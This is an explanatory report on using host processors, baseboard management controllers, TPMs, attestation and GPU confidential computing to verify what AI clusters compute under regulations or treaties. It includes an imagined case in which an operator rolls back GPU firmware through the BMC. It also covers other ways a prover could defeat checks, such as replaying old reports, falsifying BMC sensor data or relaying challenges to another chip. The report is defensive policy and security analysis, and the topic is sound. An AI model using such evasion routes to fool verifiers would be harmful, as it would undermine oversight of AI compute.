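# Can host processors, baseboard management controllers and firmware help verify what AI clusters compute?

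## The parts of an AI server and what each can see, change and sign

An AI server is a computer for training large AI models and running them for users, which is called inference. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once, do most of the arithmetic. The host, meaning the server's main processor and the software that runs on it, loads programs and data and passes them to the GPUs. The host starts from host firmware, the code known as BIOS or, in its modern form, UEFI. Nearly every server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate small computer on the server board that administrators use to control, monitor and update the machine remotely.

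These supporting parts matter to anyone who wants to check what AI companies and governments do with their computing power. Laws or international agreements may, for example, require developers to test powerful models regularly for dangerous capabilities, and someone then has to check whether developers comply. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that whatever the rule, much of the problem is identifying which models, data and code the machines used. The host, the firmware and the BMC are an obvious place to look because they start, feed and monitor the GPUs. But whoever runs the server also controls these parts, and may be the party under suspicion.

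### From power-on to a running job

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, publishes detailed manuals for a server named the DGX B300. According to NVIDIA, it has eight B300 GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each and two Intel Xeon host processors, and it draws 14.5 kilowatts.

The BMC starts first, as soon as the server has electricity. A light on the front panel flashes once a second while the BMC is running and the host is still off. If fewer than three of the twelve power supplies work, the server stays in this state, with only the BMC available.

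When somebody presses the power button or gives the same command through the BMC, the host firmware runs a power-on self-test, then goes through a list of places from which it can load an operating system, such as a disk or a network address. NVIDIA ships the DGX B300 with its own version of Ubuntu Linux, a GPU driver, and CUDA, the software through which programs use NVIDIA's GPUs. A cloud company may run a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual machines for different customers. A customer's virtual machine can then contain the driver and control a GPU, while the cloud company still controls the hypervisor, the firmware and the BMC.

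The driver then starts the GPUs, which have their own firmware. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced this sequence on the H100, an earlier NVIDIA GPU, by intercepting the driver's launch steps. The GPU firmware comes bundled with the driver. The driver copies it into the host's memory and sends the GPU the address of the first piece, along with the hashes, public keys and signatures needed to check it. A small security processor on the GPU copies that piece and runs it only if NVIDIA's signature is valid. The first piece then checks and loads the main management firmware. So the host delivers the GPU's firmware but cannot substitute its own version, provided the signature check works. The B300 is from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, and the driver code suggests that a different processor on the GPU can also do the first check there. NVIDIA has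 not documented the exact sequence inside the chip.

A training program on the host reads data from storage and uses CUDA to put GPU programs, data and lists of commands where a GPU can fetch them. The GPU executes the commands and writes a signal to memory when it has finished. Because host software prepares the programs, data and commands, it can record all of them.

In a GPU's ordinary mode, the host's administrators can also read and change the GPU's control registers and memory directly. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks most of this access. Gu and colleagues compared the two modes on an H100 by reading the whole 16-megabyte register window in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the fields returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 fields) in confidential mode.

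The host may not see everything, even in ordinary mode. On the DGX B300, the network cards for traffic between servers connect directly to the GPUs, so data that GPUs in different servers exchange during training can bypass the host's processors. A host log could accurately record which program started and when, but contain nothing about that exchange.

### What the BMC is for

CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, describes baseboard management controllers (BMCs) as trusted components that work separately from the operating system and firmware and allow remote management even when the system is shut down. Each BMC has its own firmware, operating system, network connection and IP address, according to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026). Remote management is useful because a data centre may hold thousands of servers, and staff would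 otherwise have to go to the rack whenever one hangs.

According to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*, the controller on the DGX B300 reads temperature, voltage and fan-speed sensors, keeps an inventory of parts, and shows every GPU's serial identifier and firmware version. It also provides a remote console and can switch the server on and off and install firmware. An administrator can view and download its event logs but can also erase some of them, which limits their value as evidence. None of the readings NVIDIA lists identifies the model, data or code the GPUs are using.

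Administrators reach a BMC through a web page or through two standard interfaces for automated tools. The older is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), and the newer is Redfish, a web-based standard from the industry group DMTF. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* describes how an administrator can, through Redfish, change firmware settings, reorder the places from which the host tries to load its operating system, cap the server's power, and attach a disk image over the network. By default the server accepts only firmware newer than its current version, but an administrator can override that rule.

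In a large installation, the BMCs sit on a separate network from the training traffic. NVIDIA's *Management Servers* specifies a slow "out-of-band" network for IPMI and Redfish that connects to every device in the cluster, and a fast network for training. NVIDIA's *Connecting to DGX B300* advises customers to restrict access to the management port. But NVIDIA also deliberately provides an internal link between host and BMC, so somebody who controls the host and has a BMC password can reach the BMC without using the out-of-band network.

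The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls BMC firmware "highly privileged" and warns that an attacker can use it to control a server while bypassing ordinary security tools. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* reports that such an attacker could disable two of the protections described below, the Trusted Platform Module and UEFI Secure Boot. Security researchers continue to find serious flaws in BMCs. For verification, the server's owner matters at least as much as an intruder, because the owner has the administrator's password and doesn't need to exploit a flaw.

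### Hashes, signatures and the boot chain

Any evidence that a suspect cannot simply edit relies on hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function, written H here, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the first. With a digital signature, the holder of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that it has not changed since.

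A signature is useful only if the verifier has reason to trust the key that made it. That trust ultimately rests on a root of trust, which NIST's *Hardware root of trust* defines as an "inherently trusted combination of hardware and firmware that maintains the integrity of information". "Inherently" here means that nothing else inside the machine checks the root of trust, so a verifier relies on the manufacturer to have built it properly.

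Secure boot is a start-up process that blocks code without an approved signature. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes the version most servers use, in which the firmware stores certificates for approved signers and a deny list of certificates and hashes for code it must reject. If nobody can sign the code, the vendor or the system's owner can approve it by storing its hash instead. Secure boot protects an owner very well against intruders. It gives an outside auditor less assurance, because the owner can approve software the auditor doesn't know about.

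Measured boot takes a different approach: it lets code run but records a hash of each piece first, so that somebody can find out afterwards what ran. The record usually goes into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a set of protected registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only "extend" the register, which Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, describe as a one-way hash, so that nobody can remove a measurement afterwards. The rule is:

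new = H(old || measurement)

The two bars mean "joined end to end". In a simple example, the register starts at zero and the server loads its firmware, then a bootloader (a small program that finds and starts the operating system), then the kernel (the operating system's core). Their hashes are m1, m2 and m3, in that order.

1. Before the firmware runs, the register becomes R1 = H(0 || m1).
2. Before the bootloader runs, the firmware extends the register to R2 = H(R1 || m2).
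3. Before the kernel runs, the bootloader extends it to R3 = H(R2 || m3).

R3 depends on all three pieces and on their order. If someone replaces the bootloader, step 2 gives a different value, R2′. The rogue bootloader runs only after the firmware has recorded it, and it cannot undo the record. To make the register show R3, it would have to find an x for which H(R2′ || x) = R3, which is infeasible with a good hash function. A checker who has the list of measurements can repeat the three calculations and compare the result with the register.

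The weak point is the first measurement. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet standards community's reference text on remote attestation, notes that a TPM does not collect measurements itself and needs another component to supply them. If the first component supplies false hashes, the TPM will store them and every later calculation will agree with them. Designers therefore have the first measurement taken by code that nobody can rewrite, or by a separate chip.

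### Attestation

Attestation is a signed report of what hardware and software a machine has loaded, which someone elsewhere checks. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM specifications, describes the process in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026). Each device has a unique key pair and a certificate from its manufacturer. It signs claims about its own state, and a verifier compares the claims with a policy and passes or fails the device. Reference values are the hashes the verifier expects for approved code.

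Google uses the method across its own data centres. Its *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes how a remote verifier checks each machine before it receives any work. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, a random number that the verifier has never used before. The machine's security chips sign their measurements together with the nonce, so nobody can replay an old report from a time when the machine was in good order. The verifier then checks the signatures, the identity of each chip and the measurements against a signed policy for that machine, and a machine that fails gets no customer jobs.

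Google also reports that most failures come from bugs in software rollouts. Within one company this is a minor problem, and automated repair fixes much of it. It would be a serious problem between parties who distrust each other, because a botched update and an attempt to cheat produce the same mismatch.

The number of reference values adds to the verifier's work. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists separate firmware for the BMC, the host BIOS, a root-of-trust chip for each of those two, the TPM, the GPUs, a second management controller on the GPU tray, the switches that connect the GPUs, and the network cards. NVIDIA's sample inventory for the same server has 66 entries. A verifier who wants a complete picture needs an up-to-date reference value for each piece of firmware that matters, and some assurance that the approved version is harmless.

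The BMC has a modest role in attestation, despite its powers elsewhere. In Google's design it passes requests to the security chips and returns their signed answers, and Google calls it "unprivileged from an attestation perspective". The switch unit of NVIDIA's rack-scale GB200 system works in much the same way. According to NVIDIA's documentation, a dedicated root-of-trust chip signs the measurement of the BMC's firmware, another signs the host firmware's, and the BMC collects the results. A TPM separately signs the measurements of the bootloaders and some firmware settings, which do not pass through the BMC. An attacker who controlled the BMC could therefore block or delay a report, but could not forge one without a key that the BMC does not hold.

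### Which parts observe, alter and sign

The table below shows what each part of a DGX B300-type server can see, change and sign when its GPUs are in ordinary mode. "Signing key" means a key that the manufacturer certifies, so that an outsider can tell which hardware produced a signature. This excludes the key for a BMC's web page, which the owner can generate or replace.

| Part | Can observe | Can alter | Signing key for attestation |
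|---|---|---|---|
| Host processor and its software | Programs, data and commands that it sends to the GPUs; GPU memory and registers | What the GPUs run; its own logs and any record it keeps of a job | Yes in the processor hardware, on models with confidential computing; none in the operating system |
| Host firmware | Devices present at start-up; the first code that the host loads | Start-up settings, including secure boot; the early measurements that go to the TPM | Normally none; a security chip signs on its behalf |
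| BMC | Temperatures, power, parts inventory, GPU identifiers and firmware versions, event logs, the console screen | Power state, boot order, firmware settings, firmware versions, attached disk images | None; a separate chip signs the measurement of its firmware |
| GPU firmware | Commands and memory on its own GPU | How the GPU manages its memory and work | Yes, from a key that the manufacturer burns into the chip |
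| Security chip (TPM or root-of-trust chip) | Only the hashes that it receives, or the firmware image that it guards | A root-of-trust chip can reject a firmware update; a TPM changes nothing outside itself | Yes |

The parts of an AI server that can observe a job in the most detail are mostly not the parts that can sign. Host software could describe a training run in detail, but whoever controls the host can rewrite the description. A TPM's signature is hard to forge, but the TPM receives a few dozen hashes at start-up, and these don't show which model the GPUs later trained.

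Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that isolate a program from the rest of the machine and let it prove what it is. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) outlines how the host processor and GPU can be combined for this. The host processor signs a measurement of the software in a protected virtual machine at launch, and the GPU supplies its own signed report. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 derives its attestation key, which signs the GPU's report, from a secret in the chip and measurements of the firmware it has loaded, so different firmware leads to a different key.

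### Provers, verifiers and three relationships

In computer security, the prover is the party whose computing somebody wants to check, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Birkholz and colleagues use "verifier" more narrowly, for the role that appraises a machine's report, and call whoever acts on the result the "relying party". Writers on AI governance usually use "verifier" to mean the whole auditing side.

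Baker and colleagues say the verifier has to confirm both that the computing the prover declares happened as described and that no large-scale computing went undeclared. The second is harder to confirm with evidence from inside a server, because even a perfect report from one machine contains no information about another machine that the prover never mentioned. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets two conditions for ruling out undeclared work within a cluster. The prover must be unable to tamper with the evidence, and the prover's claims must be accurate and consistent with one another.

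How hard it is to meet the first condition depends on who owns the machine. In one common case, the verifier is a cloud provider checking a tenant, a customer who rents its servers. The provider owns the hardware, has the BMC passwords, installs the firmware and usually runs the hypervisor, so the tenant has little chance to tamper with the provider's records. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a proposal by Lennart Heim and colleagues that governments should use cloud providers as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious about what the records can support. Billing data and usage metadata cover only one provider, and a customer whom one company turns away can split the work among several others. Software that tells AI training apart from other work does well in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against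 customers who disguise their jobs.

The tenant also has interests to protect, since its code and data may be very valuable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that confidential computing could let customers prove specific facts to a provider or regulator, such as not having used a certain dataset, without handing over the data. This would be a new use for the technology, which chip makers designed mainly to protect the tenant from the cloud company. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the adversary may control the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor.

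A regulator that checks a company is in a weaker position, at least technically. A large AI developer may own its servers, in which case it holds every administrator password, controls physical access to the building, and has no cloud provider keeping separate records. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust a machine on its own premises but distrust the same model on somebody else's. However, the regulator has the legal power to inspect sites, question staff and punish false statements, and a company with thousands of employees would find it difficult to falsify firmware across a whole data centre without any of them noticing.

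In the remaining case, a state checks a rival state, perhaps under a treaty. The state being checked may have an intelligence service, chip engineers and years to prepare, and it can order its companies to cooperate in a deception. The Trusted Computing Group, which otherwise promotes attestation, acknowledges that a software hash alone means little if a government compels a cloud provider to install a compromised version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests instead a registry of how each chip spent its time, with the verifier re-running some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. It calls the need for such a data centre "a tall order".

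Rival states may not trust the same manufacturers either. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for verification that relies on features built into AI chips. Each signing key in the table above gets its authority from a chip maker's certificate, and NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American. A Chinese verifier might well distrust their certificates as evidence of what a server in the United States had loaded, and the US government would have the same doubt about a Chinese chip maker's certificate for a server in China.

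## The view that an attested server can vouch for itself

A verifier who accepts the chip makers' certificates can learn a good deal about a server without trusting its owner. The processor and the GPUs each sign their reports with a key that the owner is not supposed to be able to read. Some people who work on AI verification want to build on these reports. Aarne, who works on compute policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025) that verifiability should be one of the security properties of AI data centres. A data centre is verifiable in this sense if whoever runs or uses it can make claims about its configuration and operation that third parties can check.

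### The case for building on what exists

Much of the technology is already on sale. In May 2025 Aarne described attestation and confidential computing as a patchwork, and proposed extending them to cover a whole data centre and adding tamper-evident security cameras that third parties could access and verifiable controls on who gets in. The patchwork has grown since. The software company Red Hat (2026) lists NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as supported and the newer Rubin generation as coming, and NVIDIA describes its Rubin rack as "now in full production".

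Companies also have their own reasons to buy confidential computing. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, when a proprietary model runs on somebody else's servers, its owner worries that administrators will copy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and customers worry that the operator or the model's owner will look at their data. Confidential computing protects both the weights and the data, so a regulator who relied on it would be asking for something many companies already want. Aarne suggests that AI developers could use it to show regulators that they meet security requirements from moment to moment. In future, states might use it to check, without seeing the weights, that a model runs with particular safeguards against misuse or reasons in human-readable text.

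For hosts and BMCs, the most important argument concerns the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. In an ordinary server this includes the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the firmware and the administrators. A confidential virtual machine has memory that the host's own system software cannot read or alter. The Trusted Computing Group points out that newer GPUs can encrypt their traffic into such a machine, and that this "finally removes the host OS from the trust boundary". Gu and colleagues' threat model goes further and assumes that an attacker may use the BMC to reconfigure a GPU, replace its firmware or move it from one virtual machine to another. If the design holds up under those assumptions, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the BMC or the BIOS can stop a job but can't read it or forge evidence about it.

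Aarne acknowledges that many of the protocols have yet to be developed and that much of what does exist is not standardized, so governments can neither mandate it nor base an agreement on it. Over a year later, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, still listed inconsistent implementations and gaps in policy standards among the industry's open problems.

### From the processor's signature to the model's key

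The sequence starts with the processor. Intel recommends checking the processor and GPU together, because the GPU's protection relies on the processor to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data that passes between them.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are technologies for confidential virtual machines. In both, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key that the hypervisor never receives. It also hashes the software the virtual machine starts from and signs the result.

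The GPU then starts in confidential mode. Its permanent boot code checks its earliest firmware, and on servers with a separate controller chip, that chip checks the firmware too. The NVIDIA driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, opens an encrypted session with the GPU, and the two agree on a shared secret across a link that the host can watch. From this secret they derive separate keys for each kind of traffic, 44 in all on the H100 that Gu and colleagues examined. Data then passes in encrypted form through a "bounce buffer", a region of ordinary memory that the host can see.

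A chain of five certificates connects the GPU's permanent key to NVIDIA:

1. The attestation certificate contains the public half of the key that signs the GPU's reports. The GPU's permanent key signs this certificate.
2. The device identity certificate identifies the individual chip.
3. The provisioner certificate belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signed the device identity certificate.
4. The model certificate covers the type of GPU (nothing to do with AI models).
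5. The root certificate is NVIDIA's own, and everything above depends on it.

The GPU supplies the first two certificates and the driver supplies the rest. Because an attacker might have tampered with the driver, the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, in signed files with their own certificate chain, and compares them with the report record by record. As in Google's design, a nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old report. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier issues the nonce, and software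 in the virtual machine collects evidence bound to that nonce from the processor and the GPU.

| Step | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the confidential virtual machine | The processor, with a key that Intel or AMD certifies | The verifier, or a service such as Intel Trust Authority |
| Identity of the GPU | NVIDIA, through the certificate chain | The verifier, with NVIDIA's revocation service |
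| GPU firmware and driver | The GPU, with its attestation key | The verifier, or NVIDIA's remote attestation service |
| Reference values for the GPU | NVIDIA | The verifier |
| Result of the checks | The service that carried them out | The key broker, before it releases the model's key |

The key broker is a program outside the server that holds the key that decrypts the model. In NVIDIA's design, software inside the virtual machine requests the key from the broker and sends its evidence. The broker forwards the evidence to an attestation service, which checks it against the policy and may pass part of the checking to NVIDIA or Intel. If the evidence passes, the broker sends back a token, which the virtual machine exchanges for the key. The model is then readable only in protected memory.

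The Trusted Computing Group warns that a verifier that only logs attestations where nobody looks will have no effect on security, so the verifier needs some privilege to grant or withhold. In a commercial deployment, a decryption key works well as that privilege. A regulator would have to attach some other consequence, such as a fine, to a failed or missing attestation, because a developer that trained a model already has the weights and doesn't need anybody's permission to decrypt them.

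It also matters who decides what counts as approved. For the GPU, NVIDIA makes the chip, certifies its key, publishes the reference values and offers a service that checks the chip against them. For the rest, NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for containers (packaged applications) has the software provider and the platform operator register the reference values. This is reasonable when the operator is a contractor but a bad idea when the operator is the suspect. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives ownership of the reference values to a separate key-release authority, and an outside verifier would probably want to control that role.

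The protection against the host is strong but incomplete. Gu and colleagues intercepted the traffic between driver and GPU on an H100 and decoded 1,588 types of command. The contents of the commands were encrypted, but most of the metadata was in plain text. A hostile host could therefore see which types of command the driver was sending, and might be able to reorder, repeat or skip some. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata too. They could not determine how well the CUDA path is protected, because NVIDIA does not publish that code.

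### One imagined verification, and how it could fail

Suppose a developer called Alder wants to offer its model from a data centre abroad that belongs to another company, Birch. Alder has built a software image that contains the program for running the model and a filter against misuse. Birch stores the encrypted weights, and Alder keeps the key. (The names and values are invented.)

1. Birch switches eight B300 GPUs to confidential mode and starts Alder's image as a confidential virtual machine. The processor hashes the image and gets 9c41.
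2. Alder's verifier sends a new nonce, 5e07.
3. Software in the virtual machine collects one signed report from the processor and eight from the GPUs. All nine contain 5e07.
4. The verifier traces the processor's signature back to Intel and finds the hash 9c41, which Alder calculated when it built the image. The filter was therefore part of what started.
5. For each GPU, the verifier checks the certificates, the nonce and the 64 records, which makes 512 records in total. All of them match NVIDIA's reference values.
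6. Alder's key broker releases the key. Birch's administrators control the host and the BMC but see neither the key nor the weights.

A month later, Birch's technicians use the BMC to install an older version of the firmware on the sixth GPU, and restart the server. NVIDIA issued that version, so its signature is valid and the GPU starts. The 64 records also match, because the verifier looks up the reference values for whichever version the report lists. The check fails only because Alder's policy also sets a minimum version. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes the driver and firmware versions among the fields of a verifier's result, so Alder can write such a rule, but it has to remember to.

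The broker now withholds the key, so the weights stay encrypted and Birch's staff see an attestation denial. If they send last month's reports instead, the signatures are still valid, but the verifier rejects the reports because they contain 5e07 rather than the number in the verifier's current challenge. Removing the misuse filter from the image would not work either, since the processor would then sign a hash other than 9c41. Birch has to reinstall the current firmware and answer a new challenge.

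A successful check describes the server at start-up. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, attestation is typically a one-time event, after which the workload runs without further checks. That is weaker than the moment-to-moment proof Aarne has in mind. But Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the hardware prevents changes to the GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset, and a verifier can request a new report at any time. A new report still would not show what the approved program had computed in the meantime, so some researchers want to extend attestation to signed records of training and inference.

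The user or the software that manages the servers must also enforce the attestation result. NVIDIA notes that a GPU does not become ready for work automatically when it passes attestation, so one of them must mark it as ready. Alder has good reason to wait for a passing result before doing so, but a tenant under suspicion might mark the GPU as ready without one.

### Attesting every part of the machine

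The processor's and GPU's reports leave out much of the server. A network card, for example, may have its own processor and firmware. Google's design addresses this with several roots of trust in one machine, each of which measures and reports on one section. One might cover the code that started on the main processor, and another the code that started on a network card. A verifier challenges all of them and combines their answers, a process called composite attestation.

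Google writes a policy for each machine, listing the answers to expect. For every root of trust, the policy gives the certificate that validates its signatures, the chip's unique identity, its location in the machine, the firmware version it should run and the measurements expected at each stage of start-up. Google's control software generates the policy from a model of the machine's hardware, which it updates after repairs, and a list of the software that should be on the machine.

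Google then signs the policy and stores it on the machine it describes. The machine can't alter the signed policy, and each policy has a serial number that Google can revoke to stop a machine from presenting an old one. The verifier keeps the necessary public keys and revocation list on its own disk, so it can check a machine without contacting any other service. This matters to Google because a database outage would otherwise hold up job scheduling.

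The roots of trust are small computers with firmware that may contain bugs. To address this, Google uses two levels of keys. The manufacturer certifies a permanent key for each chip, and this key certifies a second one tied to the chip's serial number and the exact firmware it is running. If the manufacturer fixes a serious flaw, chips with the new firmware sign with different keys, so a verifier can tell them apart from chips that still have the flaw.

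A machine that passes receives short-lived credentials, which jobs need to do anything significant over Google's network. If more machines start to fail during a software rollout, Google's systems halt the rollout.

This is good evidence that attestation can work across a very large fleet, but not that it works between adversaries, since Google owns the machines, writes the policies and runs the verifier. Google also notes that attestation is only as good as the infrastructure that builds the software. Nobody can audit every piece of software in a data centre, so the Trusted Computing Group proposes that each vendor be audited once for all its customers, or that operators publish the programs they deploy, with a log that nobody can alter afterwards. Nobody has to read the log, but an operator could not install a malicious version and then hide it.

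Combining many reports creates what Nertney and Gilson describe as the problem of binding separate components into one trusted system. Without that link, a dishonest server could pass the verifier's challenge to a genuine chip in another machine and return that chip's answer as its own. Google keeps its own inventory, so it can reduce this risk by naming the exact chip it expects in each position. An outside verifier would need an inventory it trusted as much.

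False alarms are expensive too. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a single attestation result can get hardware worth millions wrongly rejected, and AI supercomputers have so little spare capacity that widespread failures would leave the whole system idle. An international verifier whose checks often failed for innocent reasons would soon come under pressure to ignore failures.

### Where the BMC's own firmware comes in

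Some servers, including NVIDIA's GB200 system, measure the BMC's firmware. Cisco lists separate hardware roots of trust for the mainboard, the BMC and add-in cards among its servers' features. Google has contributed to extending Redfish so that a verifier outside the machine can ask the BMC for measurements signed by a root-of-trust chip.

However, in the usual sequence for releasing a model's key, the processor reports on the virtual machine and the GPU reports on itself, but nothing reports on the BMC. NVIDIA's deployment guides reflect this. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a form on which people who install confidential containers record the BMC firmware, server model and BIOS version. These entries come from the hardware bill of materials, supported by a validation report from the server's manufacturer or integrator. Such documents show what somebody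 installed or intended to install. Unlike an attestation, they have no nonce and no signature from the chip, so they don't show what the BMC is running today.

The key-release policy in the same template relies on the processor's trusted computing base and NVIDIA's reference values for the GPU. The template also lists tests that must end in refusal, including an altered image, a GPU outside confidential mode and an expired certificate or similar supporting data, but none involves the BMC. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist*, which covers virtual machines, lists BIOS versions, GPU firmware and management network details, but does not name BMC firmware.

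So a server whose BMC runs unapproved firmware could pass these checks and receive the key. This is consistent with NVIDIA's approach, which assumes that the BMC may be hostile and limits what it can reach. Nertney and Mandakolathur call the BMC an "extremely powerful" side channel, through which a technician can read a GPU's performance counters. In confidential mode, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block every management path that leads to a tenant's data and restrict the others to anonymous information about the card's health. They also disable JTAG, a hardware debugging interface.

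This works well for protecting a model, but it is less helpful to a verifier who wants to use the BMC's readings as evidence. An operator who replaced the BMC's firmware could make it report false power or temperature figures, and the key-release checks would not detect the change. Even an uncompromised BMC can report less about a GPU in confidential mode. NVIDIA also turns off performance counters in the full confidential mode because an observer might use them to infer what the GPU is doing, which may be exactly what a verifier wants to learn.

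### What the protection costs

Few companies would run everything in confidential mode if it were slow. In the summer of 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reported tests on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors. The researchers, from the company Confidential.ai, ran each workload with protection on and off, using the same hardware, disks and model files. They assumed the system was secure and measured only its effect on performance.

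| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Inference, one GPU, with patched software | Under 1% |
| Inference, 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Inference, one GPU, with standard software | 34–39% |
| Training, eight GPUs | 10–13% |

GPUs do arithmetic at nearly full speed in confidential mode, and the delays come from communication. Confidential mode raises the time the host takes to launch a piece of work on the GPU from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In one test, each round of output needed about 185 launches, which should add roughly 2.3 milliseconds, and the measured increase was 2.28. Software that bundles many launches into one avoids most of this delay. The very high figure for standard software also comes from communication, because confidential mode makes the server wait while each result travels back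 from the GPU. The researchers' patches removed that wait.

The rest of the slowdown comes from encrypting traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server. Encryption reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 11–18% in direct transfers. Software patches can't remove this slowdown, which is greatest for short answers. On eight GPUs, it was 14.4% when the model produced 256 tokens (short pieces of text) per request and 1.1% at 2,048.

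Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange data constantly. A 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds per training step with protection and 13.95 without. With a more compact 8-bit number format, the protected run took 24% longer than the unprotected one. A 10–13% slowdown on a billion-dollar training run would cost $100–130 million, if the figures from one server held for a large cluster.

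NVIDIA's own results are similar. On a server with the newer B300 GPUs running a 397-billion-parameter model, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the input. NVIDIA's headline figure of "up to 98%" of normal performance is therefore near the favourable end of its table. Neither set of tests includes the time needed to start and attest a server. Commercial users also need a licence from NVIDIA.

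Overhead is no longer a strong objection for inference, at least for operators who keep their software up to date. It is still a strong objection for large training runs, and a developer would probably want something in return for accepting it.

### One GPU, one server, one rack

At first, confidential computing could not span several GPUs, and some accounts still say it cannot. The general release that NVIDIA (2024) announced that February supported a single H100 assigned to a virtual machine. Gu and colleagues also tested only one GPU at a time, because their system did not yet support more.

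NVIDIA then added a mode called Protected PCIe, in which one confidential virtual machine controls all eight Hopper GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA reports that attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Traffic between GPU and processor is encrypted, but NVIDIA left NVLink, which connects the GPUs, unencrypted for speed, so anyone able to tap it could read the data. Blackwell GPUs closed this gap. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode that encrypts NVLink and assigns up to eight of these GPUs to one virtual machine. The benchmarks above used this mode.

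NVIDIA says that confidential computing now covers a full rack in its Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 GPUs and 36 processors. VentureBeat described it as the first platform to provide rack-scale confidential computing across processors, GPUs and NVLink. Both statements are about a new product, and the speed measurements above come from eight-GPU servers.

Clusters are larger still, and the Trusted Computing Group writes of AI supercomputers with hundreds of racks. Nertney and Gilson refer to an NVIDIA "multi-node solution" for confidential computing, and say that attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system is a challenge. On Blackwell, an operator can attest each server separately and have the virtual machines encrypt what they send each other. But confidential mode blocks the direct route between GPU and network card that servers like the DGX B300 provide for training,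 so the data has to go from the GPU to its processor, across to the other server's processor and down to the GPU there. In the B200 tests, the encrypted link between processor and GPU carried between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 unprotected.

The planned remedy is a standard called TDISP, which brings devices such as GPUs and network cards inside the virtual machine's protection so that they can exchange data directly. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must support it, and so must the network card for the direct exchange to work. Gu and colleagues note that the first pieces of support entered the Linux kernel in February 2026, with more to follow. The B200 tests did not include traffic between servers, so they don't measure the overhead of attested training across many Blackwell machines.

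## Extending attestation to records of training and inference

A verifier learns from a successful attestation that an approved program started on genuine hardware. A regulator will usually also want to know which model the program produced and what data it used. A workload certificate is a signed record that links a training run, or a single output, to its specific code, data and model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that such records could also cover how much computing a run used and which training techniques it involved.

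Training the model again and comparing the results generally doesn't work. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out that the same code and data can give different weights each time, and that retraining a large model is very expensive. The record therefore has to be made during the original run.

### Declaring, checking and signing

Baker and colleagues outline a protocol for this. They assume that the host processors and the AI chips all have secure boot that reveals tampering, so the verifier can rely on particular system software running on both. The prover still writes its own training code. When it loads a job, the following happens:

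1. The prover declares whether the job is training or inference, and where the model weights, training data and users' data will sit in memory or in network packets. It doesn't describe its code separately, because the code it loads onto the host processors counts as the declaration.
2. The system software examines the code, the data in memory or both, to check that the declaration is true.
3. The system software checks that the declared model, data and code have whatever properties the rules require, such as a satisfactory result on a safety test.

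There are three ways to carry out the checks in steps 2 and 3. The system software can run them directly on the cluster. The verifier can run them under confidential computing, which lets it keep the test details secret. It can also limit the result to a few bits so that little of the prover's information leaks. Or the system software can sign a certificate for the data it logged, and the verifier can run the tests later, either under confidential computing or on a separate cluster that it trusts.

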